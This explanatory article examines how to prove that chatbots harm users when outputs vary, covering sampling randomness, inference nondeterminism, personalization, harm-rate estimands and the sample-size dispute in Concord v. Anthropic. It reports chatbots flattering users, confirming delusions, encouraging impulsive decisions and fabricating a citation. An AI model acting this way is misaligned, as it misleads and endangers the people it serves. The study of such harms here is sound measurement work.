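# Proving that an AI model harms a population when every user gets different outputs

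## Why do users of the same model get different outputs?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build chatbots on such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them about homework, contracts, medication and marriages. Some replies cause harm, such as when a chatbot goes along with a delusion or gets a drug dose wrong. Lawyers, regulators and researchers then want to know whether the chatbot does this to its users generally or did it once to one person. This is hard to establish because users rarely get the same text. Two people can type the same question into what the company sells as the same model, on the same afternoon, and get different answers.

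Some of the difference is due to chance. The rest comes from material that the company's software adds to a user's question before the model processes it, and from changes the company makes to the product.

### Drawing a reply one token at a time

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

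A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly across the vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system handling a refund dispute has only four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

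| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At a temperature of 1, if a million customers sent the same request, about 19,000 would get a denial, and nothing about those customers would explain why.

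In real text the effect compounds because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. A single different word early on can change the rest of the reply. Each reply is therefore one draw from an output distribution, meaning the range of replies a system could give in a certain situation, with the probability of each. Nobody can write that distribution out in full, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ continuations of just twenty tokens.

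### Variation at temperature zero

Engineers can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of repeated inference, which means running a trained model. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

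The cause is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A company's server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks. The wording of a reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes from one user's conversation to another's.

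When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions came out the same. The fix slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A later implementation reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Batching isn't the only cause of different outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines divergence that arises when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request, even when every request runs alone. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described repeatability at temperature zero as something that engineers wrongly take for granted.

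Chance can affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request or answers it, as well as how it words a response. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though some of that came from inconsistent labelling.

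These models are far smaller than the commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not carry over, and the pattern is perhaps more useful. The models were by far the least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, while they treated the 15 prompts about self-harm almost uniformly. Chance seems to matter most where training left the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests vague.

### What the software adds to the question

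The user's question is often a small part of what the model processes. The company puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions that most users never see. The software adds the conversation so far and may add retrieved documents or web pages. If any of this differs, a second attempt does not really repeat the first. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page can change even when the random seed is fixed.

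Many chatbots also keep a memory of the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, uploaded files and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail. Memory can also change the wording of ChatGPT's web searches, so two users may get answers based on different web pages. Personalization is the general name for changes in a system's replies caused by what it has stored or inferred about the user.

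OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in 2026, compares ChatGPT's replies with and without memory to a question about what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a generic shopping checklist, but with memory it named a particular flash trigger to fit the camera and housing the user already owned. OpenAI released the system first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts over the following weeks, so for a time, which memory system ChatGPT used depended on where the user lived and whether they paid.

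Personalization can also make replies worse, and the best-studied way is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, then asked the model a question on which that misconception points to the wrong answer. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the user's mistaken option. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when its input included the full earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it instead included short notes on that conversation from Mem0, a commercial memory product. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 1.6% and 40.2%.

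According to the researchers, this happens because the notes tend to keep the user's claim and drop the correction that followed it. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions (1.1% to 3.5% for GPT-5.2). They tested add-on memory products with invented conversations, so the results don't show how far ChatGPT's or Claude's built-in memory does the same.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the personal advice that several models gave with and without real user histories, collected from 38 students in the United States who used a study chatbot for two weeks. A memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Memory can evidently push replies in a harmful direction, but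 the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the subject. The effects of context also go beyond sycophancy. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) found that 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini got more varied recommendations through their own accounts than the models alone gave.

### A product that keeps changing

A model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. One of them went badly, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the chronology.

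A small number of users got the new version early in an A/B test, in which a company gives different groups different versions and compares the results. The full rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A user who asked ChatGPT the same question on the Wednesday before the rollout, that Saturday, the following Monday morning and the Wednesday after that could have received answers from three different set-ups, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

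Infrastructure faults also make outputs vary. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for some users but not others. In its worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

### Drugs, labels and recommenders

Older kinds of mass harm rarely pose this problem. Patients react differently to a defective drug, but the tablets all contain the same compound, so a chemist can learn about thousands of them by testing a few. A judge assessing a misleading label can read the same words that every buyer could read.

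Like a chatbot, a recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on a streaming site, shows different people different things, but it selects from items that already exist. An investigator can list the videos, watch them and count who got which. A chatbot's reply may exist in only one conversation. Cha (2026) draws this distinction in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, explaining that personalization in a generative system changes how likely each possible output is, and that there is no fixed catalogue to inspect.

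Cha concludes that tests on a system with no memory of the user will miss harms that develop over a long series of exchanges. Her position paper offers no measurements of its own, but the memory experiments suggest the same thing.

### What one screenshot can prove

A genuine screenshot of a chatbot encouraging a user to stop taking prescribed medication proves that the system can produce such a reply in at least one situation. It reveals very little about how often that happens, because people post shocking replies whether they turn up in one conversation out of ten or one out of ten million. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even very rare replies will reach somebody.

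The picture also tends to leave out what caused the answer. ChatGPT can list some of the memories and files behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, and a shared link to the conversation doesn't include it.

Typing in the same question and getting a harmless reply also proves little. In the Feynman experiment, a sceptic trying to reproduce the "New York City" reply would have failed about 99 times in 100, even with the same model, the same prompt and the temperature at zero. In a real dispute, the sceptic will also have a different account, different memories and possibly a newer version of the model, so their replies will come from a different distribution. Repeated failures do begin to count as evidence against a high rate, but the rarer the reply, the more failures it takes.

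Even the developer can fail to reproduce a real fault. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its internal tests reproduced the problem. It eventually traced the complaints to three changes, each of which had affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. One was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic had shipped it after weeks of testing showed no ill effects, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop in quality, InfoQ (2026) reported.

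Anyone who wants to make a claim about a population of users therefore needs evidence about a large number of replies. There are four main ways to get it:

- Statistical sampling takes a random selection of replies or conversations and uses the share of harmful ones to estimate the rate in the whole.
- In an outside audit, people who usually don't work for the company put chosen inputs to the system and record what comes back.
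- Reconstruction from stored conversations uses saved records to establish what replies people actually received, and sometimes runs the same conversations again.
- Simulated users are language models that play the human side of a conversation, which lets researchers stage thousands of exchanges without exposing anyone to harm.

Plaintiffs need evidence of harm across a population to persuade a court that a product injured them and that their cases belong together. A regulator has to decide whether a company broke a rule that protects all its customers, most of whom will never complain. Safety evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, often have to judge a model before its release, when there are no real conversations to sample.

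## What is a common harm if no two users saw the same thing?

When every user gets different text, "the chatbot harms its users" could mean that the replies share a harmful feature, that they all come from one design choice, or that the system raises everyone's risk even though few people are injured. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false, so anyone counting harmful replies first has to decide which claim they are testing.

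### Three versions of the claim

The first claim is about content. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai for their potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments and actions. On the scale for beliefs, a conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. In some of the severe conversations, Claude agreed that technical glitches and workplace encounters proved a conspiracy against the user. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. These conversations share very little text beyond emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", but they meet the same definition. To prove this kind of claim, an investigator needs a clear definition of the harm and a count of the conversations that meet it.

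The second claim is about cause. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o led the model to flatter some users and encourage others to act on impulse. Those replies may not look alike, but they have a common origin. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to explore how much the effects of one design trait can vary. In one set of 10,000 runs, a sycophantic chatbot talks to an idealized user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Every run starts from the same beliefs, but the outcomes vary widely, and some of these users still spiral into delusion. They generally do so less often with a chatbot that makes things up but isn't sycophantic. That comparison is what links the outcomes to sycophancy. A claim about cause always needs a comparison of this kind, with and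 without the design choice. (Real people aren't ideal reasoners, so the simulations can't tell us how often this happens in practice.)

The third claim is about risk. Suppose a drug raises the yearly chance of a heart attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It puts everyone who takes it at greater risk, although 998 in 1,000 will have no heart attack that year. Similarly, if a chatbot has a small chance of giving any user a dangerous answer, users who got a safe answer faced the same risk as those who didn't. Testers can easily miss a risk like this. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), safety tests that collect only one or a few replies to each question may give false reassurance.

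Evidence for one claim may not support the others. The users who complained about Claude Code all reported a decline in quality, but Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, so similar harms don't always have the same cause. Even a shared cause doesn't prove that everyone is at risk, because a design choice may be dangerous only to people in a particular situation.

### Choosing what to count

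An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, and statisticians try to choose it before they examine the data. For a chatbot, the obvious estimands are harm rates, meaning the share of replies, conversations or users that meet a stated definition of harm. These rates can differ greatly for the same system over the same period.

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users who each have ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, for a total of 52 billion conversations a year. If one conversation in 50,000 is harmful, that is 1.04 million harmful conversations a year. The company could truthfully say that 99.998% of conversations are harmless. If each conversation contains ten replies and each harmful conversation contains only one bad reply, the company could also report one bad reply in 500,000.

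Neither figure is a user's chance of having at least one harmful conversation over a year. If every conversation has the same chance p of being harmful, and one conversation doesn't affect the next, the chance that n conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful conversation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/50,000 and n = 520, this is about 1.03%, or roughly 1 user in 97.

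Real figures also differ depending on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures indicate roughly how many people are in situations where a bad reply could be dangerous, but they aren't harm rates because they describe the state of the users and not the quality of the replies.

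A model's failure rate on a test can also differ from its failure rate among users. In the same publication, OpenAI reports that an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27% of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, so the result does not show that the earlier version failed 73% of distressed users.

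Social media companies were arguing about units before chatbots became popular. Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021), in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, reported for Meta that bullying and harassment made up 5 to 6 of every 10,000 content views on Instagram. That rate per view is small, but by the formula above, someone who views 1,000 posts in a week would have about a 42% chance of seeing at least one case, if the cases were evenly spread.

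Around the same time, Arturo Bejar, a former head of user protection at Facebook who had returned as a consultant, was looking at Instagram's internal surveys. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee, the initial data indicated that as many as 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying in the previous seven days. Both figures could be true, because Meta's is based on views and the survey's is based on people. They also define bullying differently, since Meta left out cases that its reviewers couldn't identify without more information, such as a report from the victim.

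Meta told a reporter that the two kinds of figure "measure two different things", according to the NZ Herald. They do, but that doesn't settle whether the company misled the public by publishing only one of them. A group of US states accused it of doing so, according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025). In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

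Critics can get units wrong too. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2023) wrote that Instagram users were 100 times more likely to report witnessing bullying in the past week than Meta's prevalence figures implied. That ratio is meaningful only if someone first converts Meta's rate per view into a rate per person per week.

Some important quantities aren't rates of this kind at all:

- Severity is how bad the harm is. Two chatbots may each go wrong in 1 conversation in 50,000, but one gets a statistic wrong and the other confirms a delusion.
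- A difference between groups compares the rates that different people face. In the imaginary chatbot, 10% of users could face a risk of 1 in 10,000 while the rest face 1 in 90,000, and the overall rate would still be 1 in 50,000. On the other hand, a chatbot that harms every group equally has a difference of zero.
- Excess injuries are those that would not have happened without the chatbot. Some people who talk to a chatbot during a crisis would have come to harm anyway, so the number of injured users isn't the number of injuries the chatbot caused.

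Linking replies to injuries takes separate evidence, and researchers often lack it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate AI ethics, found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. Sharma and colleagues separate potential harm from actual harm. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give the share of severe conversations that did damage, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations they had rated as moderate.

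The rate of harm can also fall while the total rises. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's figures for one class of sensitive conversations to estimate that harm per exposure fell by almost half while the number of exposures roughly tripled, so total harm rose. A company that reports the falling rate and a regulator that reports the rising total may both be right.

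### When a few people bear most of the risk

The figure of 1.03% assumes that every user faces the same risk. Suppose instead that the same 1.04 million harmful conversations all fall on 1% of users, a million people who are perhaps prone to delusions. Their risk is then 1 in 500 per conversation, and the formula gives each of them about a 65% chance of at least one harmful conversation in a year, so about 647,000 people would be affected.

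| Who bears the risk | Risk per conversation for them | Users with at least one harmful conversation | Users with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users | 1 in 50,000 | 1,035,000 | 5,400 |
| 1 million users (1%) | 1 in 500 | 647,000 | 279,000 |
| 100,000 users (0.1%) | 1 in 50 | almost all 100,000 | almost all 100,000 |

The rate of harm per conversation is the same in every row. As the risk becomes more concentrated, fewer people have a harmful conversation, but those who do have more of them. If the damage builds up over time, as it might when a chatbot repeatedly confirms a delusion, the lower rows may be much worse than the first even though they involve fewer people. The claim that the chatbot raises everyone's risk is true only in the first row. For the other rows, an accurate claim would have to name the group in danger.

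Real risks probably vary between users. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use. OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so people who talk to ChatGPT for hours probably face more risk than those who ask a quick question.

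However, we can't tell from a difference between topics how many people are affected. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues didn't link conversations from the same user. They calculate that, at the rate they found, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those could involve 76,000 different people or a much smaller number who come back several times a day.

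An average doesn't show this kind of concentration. Financial analysts have a similar problem with investments that do well in most years and lose heavily in a few. One of their tools is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR₉₅ is the average over the worst 5% of cases. In the imaginary chatbot, the average user can expect 0.0104 harmful conversations a year however the risk is spread. If everyone faces the same risk, the average for the 5% of users at greatest risk is also 0.0104. If 1% of users bear all the risk, the average for the top 5% is 0.208, twenty times as high. Even that figure understates the risk to that 1%, who average 1.04, because the other four fifths of the top 5% face no risk.

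Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR₉₅ to language models. They gave eleven models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, including two of the eleven (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and each of the four categories got a score h between 0 and 1. The researchers added up −log(1 − h) over the four scores, so a response with several serious problems gets a very high total. CVaR₉₅ is the average total for the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

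Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.46 over all prompts and 3.50 over the worst 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 and 3.78, so it did slightly better overall and slightly worse over the worst 5%. The paper's published results table doesn't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. In the table, models with similar averages have fairly similar worst cases, and ranking the eleven models by either measure gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places.

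The worst 5% of prompts account for about 53% of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest scores, and about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest. These shares are rough because the scores are better suited to ranking than to arithmetic. Still, they suggest that as a model gets safer overall, more of the remaining risk may be concentrated in a few situations, which makes the average a worse guide to that risk.

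SHARP's worst cases are individual prompts rather than individual users. The researchers drew one response to each prompt, without any earlier conversation, and say the scores don't estimate real-world rates of harm. To find out whether a few users bear most of the risk, an investigator would need records that link each user's conversations, or a sample of users instead of conversations.

### Can anyone define the harm in advance?

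All of these quantities depend on a definition of harm that someone writes before counting. Cha thinks this approach fails when a system adapts to its users. She is concerned with "experiential" harms, meaning harms that users can identify themselves and report feeling bad about. In her view, many audits wrongly assume that researchers can specify harms outside real interaction, that members of a demographic group experience harms in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time.

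There is good evidence that outsiders miss harms that users notice. Bejar testified that when Facebook asked teenagers about their most intense bad experiences on the site, the content looked harmless to its staff in half of the cases. The staff could see a post but not the relationship behind it. OpenAI has a related difficulty with ChatGPT, because signs of danger may be spread across messages that each look ordinary.

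But defining a harm is different from finding it. Cha's own examples of what static tests may miss include suicides after long use of a chatbot. Researchers can know that encouraging suicide is harmful without observing real conversations, but they need those conversations to find out whether it happened. On this point, her argument is a good reason to study real use, but it does little to justify giving up on definitions.

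A definition of harm can also take individual differences into account. Sharma and colleagues count an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate or moves their judgments or actions away from their own values. The same advice could therefore disempower one user and not another. But a user's values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm instead of harm itself.

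Cha's second objection is that people who share a demographic identity may read the same reply differently. One person may find a recommendation thoughtful while another finds it stereotyped. Reactions to sycophancy also vary. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found flattery merely irritating, while others thought constant agreement had encouraged bad decisions or made health anxiety worse. Even the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

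*Safe for Whom?* (2025) offers a partial solution by rating how likely a reply is to harm a particular user separately from how severe the harm would be. Both scales run from 1 to 7 and are the same for everyone. Advising someone with no income to take on a large debt gets the top score for likelihood. This method handles differences in people's circumstances well, but it doesn't help when two people in the same circumstances disagree about whether a reply was insulting, the cases that interest Cha most.

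She deliberately leaves out slurs, explicit stereotypes and overt abuse because people broadly agree that they are harmful. She doesn't include wrong drug doses or encouragement to self-harm among these exclusions, but people agree at least as widely that those are harmful, so her second objection is weak for both. It is much stronger for condescension, stereotyping and moral advice.

Her third objection combines two kinds of change. The system may change as it learns about a user, which investigators can deal with by measuring repeatedly and dating each result. The user may also change. Cha gives the example of someone who enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture and later comes to see them as reductive. An investigator could ask users again after six months, but would have two answers to the same question and no obvious way to choose between them. If investigators revise the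 definition of the harm as opinions change, nobody can tell whether the harm has increased or the definition has widened. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones for this reason.

Users may not report harm as it happens. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. This supports Cha's view that people's judgments change, but a count of complaints made at the time would have missed these cases.

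Cha proposes that users should be able to flag harmful moments during a conversation and compare their interpretations with other people's, but she says these flags shouldn't count as ground truth. She also rejects the idea that a chatbot could simply learn what each person finds harmful, because people whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. She doesn't claim to have a better way of measuring harm across a population, and she acknowledges that disagreement and change "resist clean measurement".

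Surveys are probably the best way to establish a common harm when the harm depends on interpretation. Instagram asked teenagers the same question, whether they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and each teenager decided what was unwanted. Instagram could then calculate a rate without the teenagers having to agree on a definition. The rate wasn't very stable, though. The initial figure for users aged 13 to 15 was 24.4%, and according to Bejar, the research team later revised it to 13%.

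## How many outputs must be sampled to measure a rare harm?

Investigators may need millions of records to find some examples of a rare harm. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in a federal court in California, lawyers argued over how many records were needed. Concord and other music publishers sued in October 2023, accusing Anthropic of training Claude on their song lyrics and letting it reproduce them. To find out how people used Claude, the publishers asked for its records from September 2023 to March 2024, each of which pairs one prompt with Claude's output. The exact number of records is under seal, but Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, puts it in the hundreds of millions in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025).

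In March 2025 Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, accepted that searching the whole dataset would be a heavy burden and perhaps not feasible. Her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) instead required Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample and barred the company from later arguing that the sample didn't represent the six months. The two sides then had to agree on the sample's size but couldn't.

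### Why the number of hits matters most

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly, so statisticians report a range around the estimated rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The relative margin of error is half the interval's width, as a percentage of the estimated rate. For example, if the estimate is 60 lyric requests per million records and the relative margin of error is 25%, the interval runs from 45 to 75 per million.

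For a very large dataset, the number of records needed is

n = z²(1 − p) / (p·r²)

where p is the expected rate, r is the relative margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Both sides used 95% confidence and a rate of 0.006%, or 60 per million, although the publishers accepted that rate only for the sake of argument. With a margin of 25%, the formula gives 1,024,365 records, and Anthropic offered 1 million. The publishers wanted a margin of 5% and asked for 24.5 million. (The formula gives about 25.6 million for that margin.)

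In May 2025 van Keulen chose a margin of about 11.3%, which gives a sample of 5 million records. According to the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the experts' testimony showed that both sides considered any margin from 10% to 25% statistically valid. She also struck out paragraph 9 of Chen's declaration because Claude, which Anthropic's lawyers had used to format citations, had given a real article a fictitious title and the wrong authors. The sample sizes don't depend on that paragraph, since anyone can recalculate them from the formula.

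| Sample | Expected hits at 60 per million | Relative margin of error | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic's proposal) | 60 | 25.3% | 45 to 75 |
| 5 million (the court's order) | 300 | 11.3% | 53 to 67 |
| 24.5 million (the publishers' proposal) | 1,470 | 5.1% | 57 to 63 |

When p is tiny, 1 − p is close to 1, so the formula simplifies to r ≈ z/√k, where k is the expected number of hits. With 300 hits, the margin is 1.96/√300, or 11.3%, whether those hits come from 5 million records or 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many hits, so the publishers needed about 25 times Anthropic's sample to get a fifth of its margin. At a rate of 300 hits per 5 million records, a sample of 20 million, the number of ChatGPT logs at issue in a similar dispute with OpenAI, would contain about 1,200 hits and give a margin of 5.7%.

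The size of the whole dataset hardly affects the margin. If the dataset holds 500 million records, a sample of 5 million is 1% of them, and the standard correction for a finite population multiplies the margin by √0.99, which reduces it from 11.32% to 11.26%. If the dataset were ten times as large, the margin would still be 11.3%.

Anthropic made this point in its part of Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), citing earlier rulings in which courts approved a 5% sample of a population of 43,000 and a 15% sample of one of 13,000. Those samples come to 2,150 and 1,950 people, so for the same rate they would be almost equally precise despite the different percentages.

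The fraction sampled does matter when looking for one particular record. The publishers objected that a sample of 1 million records might miss rare but important events, such as a founder of Anthropic using Claude to look for their lyrics. But if that event produced one record among 500 million, even their own sample of 24.5 million would have had a 5% chance of including it. A keyword search is a much better way to find such a record.

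Anthropic also searched for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit and found about 15,000 prompt-output pairs. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers correctly said these records were not a "sample" in any sense. The records can show that particular exchanges took place, but because Anthropic selected them by search term, the share that contains lyrics is not a reliable guide to Claude's use in general.

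### Which records the sample represents

The publishers had proposed taking records from fixed days before and after they sued. Chen objected that people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, that its user base was changing fast, and that the days around the lawsuit might include unusual activity, such as tests by the publishers' own investigators. These are good objections, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias in how records are chosen.

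Van Keulen ordered a random sample, half from the 27 days up to October 18, 2023, when the publishers sued, and half from the 156 days after that. Dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratified sampling, and here it guarantees enough early records for a comparison. At 60 hits per million, each half would contain about 150 hits, with a margin of error of 16%. If the first half had 150 hits, the second would need 117 or fewer for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

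The even split overrepresents the early records, so to calculate the overall rate, an analyst has to multiply each period's rate by that period's share of all records and add the results. Suppose that traffic was the same every day and the rate fell from 120 per million before the lawsuit to 40 per million afterwards. Dividing all the hits by 5 million gives 80 per million. The correct weights are 27/183 and 156/183, which give about 52 per million. Weighting also reduces precision somewhat. If the rate was 60 per million in both periods, the margin for the whole six months is about 13.8% instead of 11.3%.

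Investigators draw their sample from a set of records called the sampling frame. In this case the frame covers six months of Claude's use, so they can't use the sample to learn how later versions of Claude behave. It may also include the publishers' own test prompts, which the court told them to count.

Chen's declaration uses the agreed rate for how often users ask for lyrics, not how often Claude provides them. If Claude refused nine out of ten such requests, 5 million records would contain about 30 replies with lyrics, and the margin of error for those replies would be 36%. A study that measures harmful replies should therefore base its sample size on how often those replies are expected to occur.

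The 0.006% rate was also an assumption. Anthropic pointed out that the publishers had treated lyric requests as extremely rare when asking for a large sample, but had alleged in their complaint that millions of records contained the word "lyric". The sample's margin of error would be 3.6% if the true rate was ten times higher, and 36% if it was ten times lower. The usual way to avoid guessing the rate is to estimate it from a small pilot sample.

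Even a precise count leaves room for argument about what it means, and a larger sample can't fix that. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the person who prompts Claude directly infringes copyright, and that the court had not ruled on that argument by October 2026. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge overseeing the case complained at a hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

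### When no harmful reply turns up

Suppose a safety evaluator reads n replies and finds none harmful. The true rate of harmful replies, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

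A thousand harmless replies therefore rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000, which would be a terrible rate for a chatbot with millions of users. The imaginary chatbot from the previous section, with one harmful conversation in 50,000, would show no failures in 98% of 1,000-conversation tests. To show that a chatbot does better than 1 in 50,000, testers would need 150,000 conversations with no failures.

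A few hits still leave the rate very uncertain. The shortcut z/√k is also unreliable for small counts, because it produces a symmetrical interval when the real uncertainty is lopsided. Statisticians usually switch to an exact interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. If a million records contain five hits, the exact interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest. The shortcut gives 0.6 to 9.4. With 300 hits, the two methods nearly agree, with an exact interval of 267 to 336 and a shortcut interval of 266 to 334.

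### Many conversations from the same user

The sample-size formula and the rule of three assume that investigators draw each record separately. The court's order meets that condition within each period, so the formula works for the share of records even if a few people wrote many of them. But to measure harm per user, investigators have to pick users at random and then collect many conversations from each. One person's conversations tend to be alike, so a twentieth conversation from the same user usually adds less information than a first conversation from a new user.

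The design effect is the factor by which variance grows because sampled items come in similar groups. If investigators take m conversations from each user, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

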